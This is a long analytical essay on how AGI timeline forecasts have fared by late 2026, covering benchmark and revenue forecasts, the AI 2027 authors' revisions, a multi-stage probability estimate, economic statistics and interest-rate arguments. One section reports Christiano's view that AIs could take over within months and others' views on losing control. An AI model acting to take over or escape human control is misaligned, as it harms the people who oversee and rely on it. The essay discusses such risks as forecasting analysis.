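| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
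| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the actual revenue. Their starting figure was several months old, but that explains only part of the error. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue for 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but Todd reports that the two passed $100 billion by July.

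Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September 2026, it had graded five and counted only the Olympiad gold medal as correct. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce that year. Such prominent predictions are probably bolder than most, and five is a small sample. Still, Musk's miss is hard to reconcile with the idea that company leaders have been only a little too optimistic.

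Forecasts that AI would leave the wider economy mostly unchanged have held up well. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and he and most of the panel correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. Overall, forecasters have tended to underestimate test scores, revenue and everyday use, while some of the boldest predictions overestimated how soon AI would replace whole jobs, and AGI depends on both kinds of progress.

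### The changing dates of the AI 2027 authors

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Its main forecasters moved their own dates later during the rest of that year, but have since moved them earlier again (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
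|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The first two rows are medians, and the last assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. SAR is the harder milestone, so Lifland's forecast changed by more than the difference between the dates. In December 2025 he gave even odds that AI would replace programmers by early 2032. Eleven months later he thought AI would probably replace the best researchers by the end of 2027.

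AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had kept to the faster trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The shorter doubling times follow from measurements, but the lower requirement is a judgment about what AI must be able to do before it can replace programmers. That judgment alone brings his date forward by about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new pace.

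Such frequent changes could mean that the forecasters respond quickly to evidence or that their model is weak. There is a rough test. If you square every change in an accurate forecaster's probability for an event, and add up the squares until the outcome is known, the expected total is

p × (1 − p),

where p is the starting probability. A forecaster who starts at 50% has an allowance of 0.25. A change of 20 percentage points uses up 0.04, so about six of them exhaust it. Someone who keeps swinging by that much for longer is probably overreacting to news, though any single case could be bad luck. Because these forecasts covered such a wide range of years, moving a median by 18 months might change the chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2030 by only 10 or 15 points. The April revision is well within what the test allows.

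The November revision is more troubling because it showed that agreement between three forecasting methods had told Kokotajlo little about whether his model was right. In August, he was struck that he got nearly the same date for an Automated Coder whether he extrapolated from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, or from revenue, and he became somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR reported a speedup that was very unlikely under his model.

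Other forecasters have moved in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individuals with good records and finds that they generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were probably responding to the same news, so their agreement adds little evidence. A good forecaster also shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to have an earlier date in three months should move it now.

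### Individual forecasts in November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic prompted another round of forecast revisions. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The most alarming forecast came from Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until they are much better at controlling and securing their systems. A takeover is a different event from the arrival of AGI, since it also depends on what AIs try to do, how much access people give them and how well the defenses work. Someone can also call for a pause without thinking a takeover is likely.

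Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 implies that AGI by 2036 is probable, since superintelligence would be able to do everything AGI can.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He expects SAR to lead quickly to AI that can do all digital work, so on his view AGI by 2036 is probable unless people deliberately delay it. He thinks humanity losing control of its future during 2027 is a real possibility, but unlikely.

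Mowshowitz warns that people who quote one another's timelines are often predicting different events. One person may mean the date when a capability first exists, while another means the date when AI changes the physical world, when people can no longer alter the outcome, or when AIs are visibly in charge. Christiano's 2027 and Patel's 2030 therefore refer to different events, and averaging them would make no sense.

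### From benchmark forecasts to AGI dates

Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but that doesn't justify moving their AGI dates earlier by the same proportion. An AGI forecast depends on how fast measured abilities will rise and how far they must rise before AI can do nearly all cognitive work, and benchmark results test only the judgment about speed.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours, and the median dates were 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Both look late, because the horizon was already 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months it would reach eight hours by about September 2027. But the two groups' median dates for AGI are 20 and 19 years after their dates for the eight-hour horizon. If the horizon reaches eight hours in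 2027 and the gap stays the same, the experts' median date for AGI moves from 2050 to 2047.

If the experts are equally wrong about the remaining time until AGI, the date changes far more. Their answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057, without assuming that it arrives this century. That was 31 years away when they answered, and the end of 2036 was less than 11. For AGI to have a 50% chance by the end of 2036, progress would have to be about three times as fast as the median expert expects. AI took roughly one year to reach a FrontierMath score that Todd expected after about five, so progress there was more than three times as fast as he forecast. Forecasts of growth and employment needed no correction.

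In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but they weren't more accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress toward AGI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away, and his disagreement with Lifland is largely about whether benchmarks measure that progress.

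The staff of the AI Futures Project did well in the same survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where progress was slower than they expected. That is a good record for one year and a reason to take their next forecasts of benchmark scores seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon AI with high scores will be able to do a manager's job.

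### Who answers the surveys

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers provides much less evidence than 2,778 independent forecasts would. A large sample removes only the errors that differ from person to person, and AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and hear the same talks. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 2,778 answers is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Most of these researchers also don't work on the most advanced models, and few have any practice at forecasting.

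Staff at the leading companies know more, since they use models that nobody outside has seen. But people who think AGI is near are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and once there they have shares and reputations that depend on the company's success. So most of them might expect AGI soon even if they had learned nothing there.

The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who say that AI will soon automate their work. It argues that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some researchers do expect it must be evidence for it. This is correct, but the evidence can be weak. If there were a 95% chance of finding such researchers when an Automated Coder is coming by 2029, and an 80% chance when it isn't, finding them would multiply the odds by only about 1.2.

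Company staff's predictions about the next year deserve more weight, because staff can see the models their employers are about to release. Todd's rule of thumb came from forecasts of that kind. If it also held for Anthropic's 2025 prediction of AGI by early 2027, which was about two years ahead, AGI would arrive by early 2031. But nobody has tested the rule on AGI, and the staff's main advantage, knowing what is already in development, helps less with longer-range forecasts.

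## The 2023 estimate below 1% by 2043, and the evidence from the economy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, and few forecasters have given a chance that low. Superforecasters' answers in 2026 imply a chance about a hundred times as high for AGI by 2047. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, for a contest in which Open Philanthropy asked for arguments that might change its views on AI.

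The contest asked about AGI in a demanding sense, meaning AI that could "perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour. Valuable tasks include physical ones, so the AI would also need good, cheap robots. An AI that could outthink anyone but cost $1,000 an hour wouldn't qualify, nor would a cheap one with serious gaps in its abilities.

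"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides the arrival of such AI into ten steps and estimates the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
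| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI don't delay it | 90% |
| Wars don't delay it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't delay it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't delay it | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The five technical steps have a 1.1% chance of all succeeding, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of disruption is 38%. On these figures, transformative AGI by 2043 would be improbable even if every technical step were certain to succeed. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave it a 41% chance by 2100, so they mainly doubted that all the steps could be completed within 20 years.

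The definition accounts for much of the low result. If AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, it doesn't need robots. It could also be expensive at first, and a few copies wouldn't require a huge expansion of chip production. Without the steps for cost, robots and chips, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to 9%, close to Davidson's starting figure of 8% for 2036. This is only a rough conversion, because the estimates for later steps assumed that AI was already cheap. Still, Sanders has said that they would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition, such as AI as smart as people.

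### Whether ten steps are too many

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but small errors in them compound quickly. Ten steps at 58% each give 0.4%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. The steps have to average above 93% for the result to pass 50%. People rarely give figures that high for anything uncertain, so someone who is slightly too cautious at every step will end up with an estimate that is far too low.

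Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a well-known example from 2015, when the political forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was under 2%. A low estimate was defensible, since his win surprised many people, but 50% was probably too low for the last stages. If Trump had already passed the first four, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and his chance at each of the last two should have been well above 50%.

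AGI could be similar. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is easy and each of the ten steps has a 90% chance of success. In the other, AI is hard and each has a 26% chance. The average chance for a single step is 58%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, nearly all of it from the easy world. After four successes, we could be almost certain that AI was easy, so we should give the fifth step a nearly 90% chance.

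Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and replied that they had already allowed for earlier successes, and that their figure for chips and power would otherwise have been much lower than 46%. Critics doubted that they had allowed for enough. For example, the estimate for depressions started from roughly the historical rate, a 10% chance of a severe one within 20 years. A world where cheap AI is about to do most jobs might have far fewer depressions, or different ones.

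Some of the steps can also compensate for each other. If algorithms were far more efficient than the brain, AI could be cheap without many more chips, and very capable AI could work with mediocre robots. An estimate that requires every step tends to leave this out. If five independent exam scores each have an even chance of being above average, so does their total, but the chance that all five are above average is only 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had averaged over a wide range of computing needs, including low ones. They also pointed out that the 70% was their probability that no war would delay AGI past 2043, not their probability of peace.

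Forecasters can make the opposite mistake. Someone who lists ten independent routes to AGI and gives each a 7% chance of success will conclude that AGI is 52% likely. Ten routes are about as easy to think of as ten obstacles, so neither calculation is worth much unless there is good evidence for the individual figures.

### Which steps look different now

The 16% for running costs was the lowest figure and now looks the least accurate. It came largely from an estimate that matching the brain would take about a million arithmetic operations each time a synapse fires. Even if that is right about the brain, AI has since done a lot of difficult work with much less computation. The text that OpenAI's agents produced while working on the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost about $15 million at public prices, or about $17 per agent-hour if all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours. An agent's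 hour isn't equivalent to a person's, but cost no longer looks like the main obstacle for the kinds of work that AI can do.

The 60% for algorithms also looks too low, at least for cognitive work. The 40% for learning is harder to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to learn slowly when it has to act in the real world and wait for the results, as in driving a car or running a company. Since 2023, AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can supply the feedback, so this progress hardly tests their claim.

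Spending on chips and power has grown enormously. In July, Wiblin estimated in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the technology industry would invest about $600 billion in AI this year. He also noted a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop ways of managing the pace of AI. The statement makes a deliberate delay somewhat easier to imagine than it was in 2023.

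One might now give algorithms 90%, learning 60%, and cost and chips 80% each, leave out robots, and keep the five original figures for avoiding disruptions. The technical steps then multiply to 35% and the disruption figures to 38%, so the two groups contribute about equally to the remaining doubt. Together they give 13%, more than 30 times the original estimate but still far from probable. An earlier deadline such as 2036 would leave less time for the technical steps, but also less time for wars and depressions.

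The figures also assume that AI won't speed up its own development very much. Sanders argued that if AI did half of the work at OpenAI, the company's 400 or so employees at the time could do the work of 800, and he didn't think that would change much. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled suggests a larger effect than he expected, even if AI caused only part of the increase.

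### Productivity, adoption and profits

Another reason for doubt is that if AI were close to doing most cognitive work, one might expect to see it in economic statistics by now. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), but part of that growth came from companies investing in data centers and chips, which counts as output whether or not the AI turns out to be useful.

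Only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of the companies surveyed said AI had affected their operating profit at all, no more than before.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted something like this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Each step takes time, and better models speed up only part of the process. A hospital adopting AI has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff, and settle who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. Where errors are dangerous, companies also have to gain experience slowly before anyone will trust the product. Narayanan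 and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

If they are right about adoption, the statistics are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. AI gains abilities before businesses put them to wide use, so productivity in 2026 would probably look ordinary whether AGI was five years away or thirty. If figures like these had an 85% chance of appearing with AGI coming by 2036 and a 95% chance without it, they would lower a 30% estimate of AGI by 2036 to about 28%. The same figures are much stronger evidence against an economic upheaval in the next two or three years, because that would require businesses to change far faster than they have so far.

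Part of the argument does apply to AGI itself. If AI lacks some skills because it lacks data from real work, as Tadepalli suggested, slow adoption would delay AI's abilities as well as their effects. For example, nobody can collect data on how well AI manages patients' treatment until hospitals let it try. Researchers could avoid some of this delay by using simulations or records of human work, but nobody knows how much.

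Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. He reports that AI still struggles to run a business. Employers' caution about adopting AI can't explain this result, because these managers already had the job. A few small experiments are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2036, but they are more relevant to AGI than the productivity figures are.

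### How fast AI revenue is growing

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than anything else in the economic data. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. By the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Revenue on this scale is evidence that customers find the company's products useful.

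The companies' profits are less clear. Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the value of financing instruments rather than the cost of running the business, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). By the third quarter, Anthropic was profitable on an adjusted basis (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026), while OpenAI's adjusted losses were still growing (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

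Growth has also been uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue didn't grow for two months and that its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

Wiblin's figures from July show how quickly a short trend can mislead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year, and he pointed out that a naive extrapolation would have it match world output in early 2028. From May to October, it grew at a pace that would multiply it by only three to four in a year. Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for more than $200 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Their latest figures add up to about $131 billion.

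Even so, Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. Its commitments to buy or lease computing capacity and related infrastructure come to about $900 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. Commitments this large make it more likely that computation will keep growing for several years. They also make the company very vulnerable if revenue falls short, and a failure of that size could end the investment boom.

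### Erdil's case for several more decades

Revenue is also central to one of the best-known arguments for longer timelines. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work (jobs that people can do from home). Automating all remote work is fairly close to AGI, although it also requires people to use the AI.

He first asked which trend a forecaster should extrapolate. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing every remote job, and people who sense that AI is becoming more impressive can't tell from that how impressive it has to be. Revenue at least measures what people will pay for. Remote jobs account for about $7.4 trillion of American wages each year, and he estimated that the world total is about $20 trillion. He then used the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to ask when AI revenue might reach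 that level.

If Nvidia's sales kept growing exponentially, they would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil thought this was too fast, because internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but growth slowed about tenfold after the dot-com boom. He preferred a curve on which the growth rate falls by around 30% with each doubling.

The same method gives widely varying dates when applied to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Getting from $131 billion to $20 trillion takes about 7.3 doublings. Their combined revenue has recently doubled in under six months, so the next doubling takes six months in three of the table's four cases.

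| Growth from late 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | Mid-2030 |
| Next doubling takes six months, then growth slows by 15% per doubling | 2033 |
| Doubles every year | Early 2034 |
| Next doubling takes six months, then growth slows by 30% per doubling | 2041 |

The $20 trillion target is just as uncertain as the growth rate. It is based on AI earning about as much as the people it replaced. If competition between AI companies pushed the price down to a tenth of human wages, AI could do all remote work for $2 trillion a year. With Erdil's 30% slowdown, revenue would reach that lower target in 2030, instead of reaching $20 trillion in 2041. But AI companies might earn $2 trillion from software and customer service alone while AI was still bad at many other jobs.

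Because the use of AI can lag behind its ability, a revenue forecast is a better guide to when AI will transform the economy than to when AGI will arrive. Erdil seems to expect a long gap. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for American economic growth above 5% as roughly 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after his median for remote work.

His argument about computation applies more directly to AGI. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents could do in 2025. Erdil expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that human brains do well. He concluded that AI would need at least as much computation as the workers it replaced. If each human brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, all of them together do about 10²⁵.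 At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-center chips could do about 4 × 10²¹, about 1/2,500 as much.

However, Wiblin says the world's available computation has been tripling every year. If that continued, it would match Erdil's total for human brains in about 2032. Remote workers are a small minority of humanity, so replacing them should take much less computation. Growth may slow before then as power and money run short, but Erdil's estimate alone does not imply that AGI will arrive after 2036.

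Erdil had also observed that AI revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared, and he wouldn't have been surprised if it fell by the end of the decade. So far it looks more likely to be rising than falling. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 50% after useful AI agents appeared in December 2025, even though newer chips are much better. A chip shortage explains part of the increase, but customers must also have found more valuable uses for the chips.

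Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that software progress would become ten times faster within ten years without much more computation, because he thought the need for experiments and data would slow it down. He admitted that his arguments on this point weren't very strong. The measurements at Anthropic haven't settled the question, because a doubling of progress is far short of a tenfold increase, and extra computation may have contributed to it.

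The essay is less opposed to short timelines than its title makes it sound. Erdil gave a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years, by early 2035. AI that could do all that work might arrive before the work is actually automated, so his chance of AGI by the end of 2036 should have been higher than 30%. So in 2025, a prominent skeptic of short timelines thought AGI by 2036 was quite possible but not probable. Since then, revenue has grown quickly and progress at Anthropic has sped up, which should raise an estimate like his somewhat.

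### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be more reliable than survey respondents'. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for those expectations in real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation.

If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. They would rather borrow and spend some of that wealth today. Less saving and more borrowing push up real interest rates. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, since they would see no point in saving. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that either expectation should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

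A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth in consumption.

Here ρ is how much people prefer to have things now, including any yearly risk of dying first, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the real rate is 3% when consumption grows 2% a year and 31% when it grows 30% a year. Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, defines "explosive growth" as growth above 30% a year in the world economy.

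Long-term rates are far below that. Thirty-year inflation-protected bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025, according to US Treasury figures, about a percentage point more than in early 2023. According to Chow and colleagues, low rates could mean either that transformative AI is unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or that markets are badly underestimating it.

But if investors gave explosive growth only a small chance, the yield would not change much. The next table applies the formula to a thirty-year bond bought now. It assumes that consumption grows 2% a year for ten years, then either continues at 2% or jumps to 30% a year.

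| Chance of 30% growth from late 2036 | Real yield on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |

The yield rises slowly at first because a bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which its payment will still be valuable. Nobody knows the values of ρ and γ well enough to tell 3.0% from 3.4%, so we can't tell from bond yields whether investors think explosive growth is impossible or give it a 10% chance. A 50% chance should be easier to detect. If the formula is even roughly right, investors don't think explosive growth is probable by the end of 2036.

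Investors could think AGI is probable without expecting rapid growth. If they expected AGI in 2033 but, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thought it would spread slowly, they might predict growth of only 3% or 4% a year. The formula would then give a real rate of 4% or 5%, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of government debt or an investment boom. Low rates are therefore mainly evidence against rapid economic change, and are evidence against AGI only to the extent that AGI would cause such change.

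The formula may not fit AI well. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made existing goods more plentiful, an extra dollar in 2045 would indeed be worth less. But if it led to entirely new things, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford them. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI also have reason to save, as do people who fear extinction but want to be ready in case it doesn't happen. This extra saving would hold rates down even if everyone expected AGI soon.

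Investors who think the market is wrong may also have little reason to correct it. They could borrow at today's low long-term rates and wait for rates to rise. But if they are right about explosive growth, much of the profit may come when they are already rich and need it least, and if they are right about extinction, they may not live to spend it. They could profit earlier if other investors changed their minds, but that might take years, and they would have to pay interest on the loan meanwhile.
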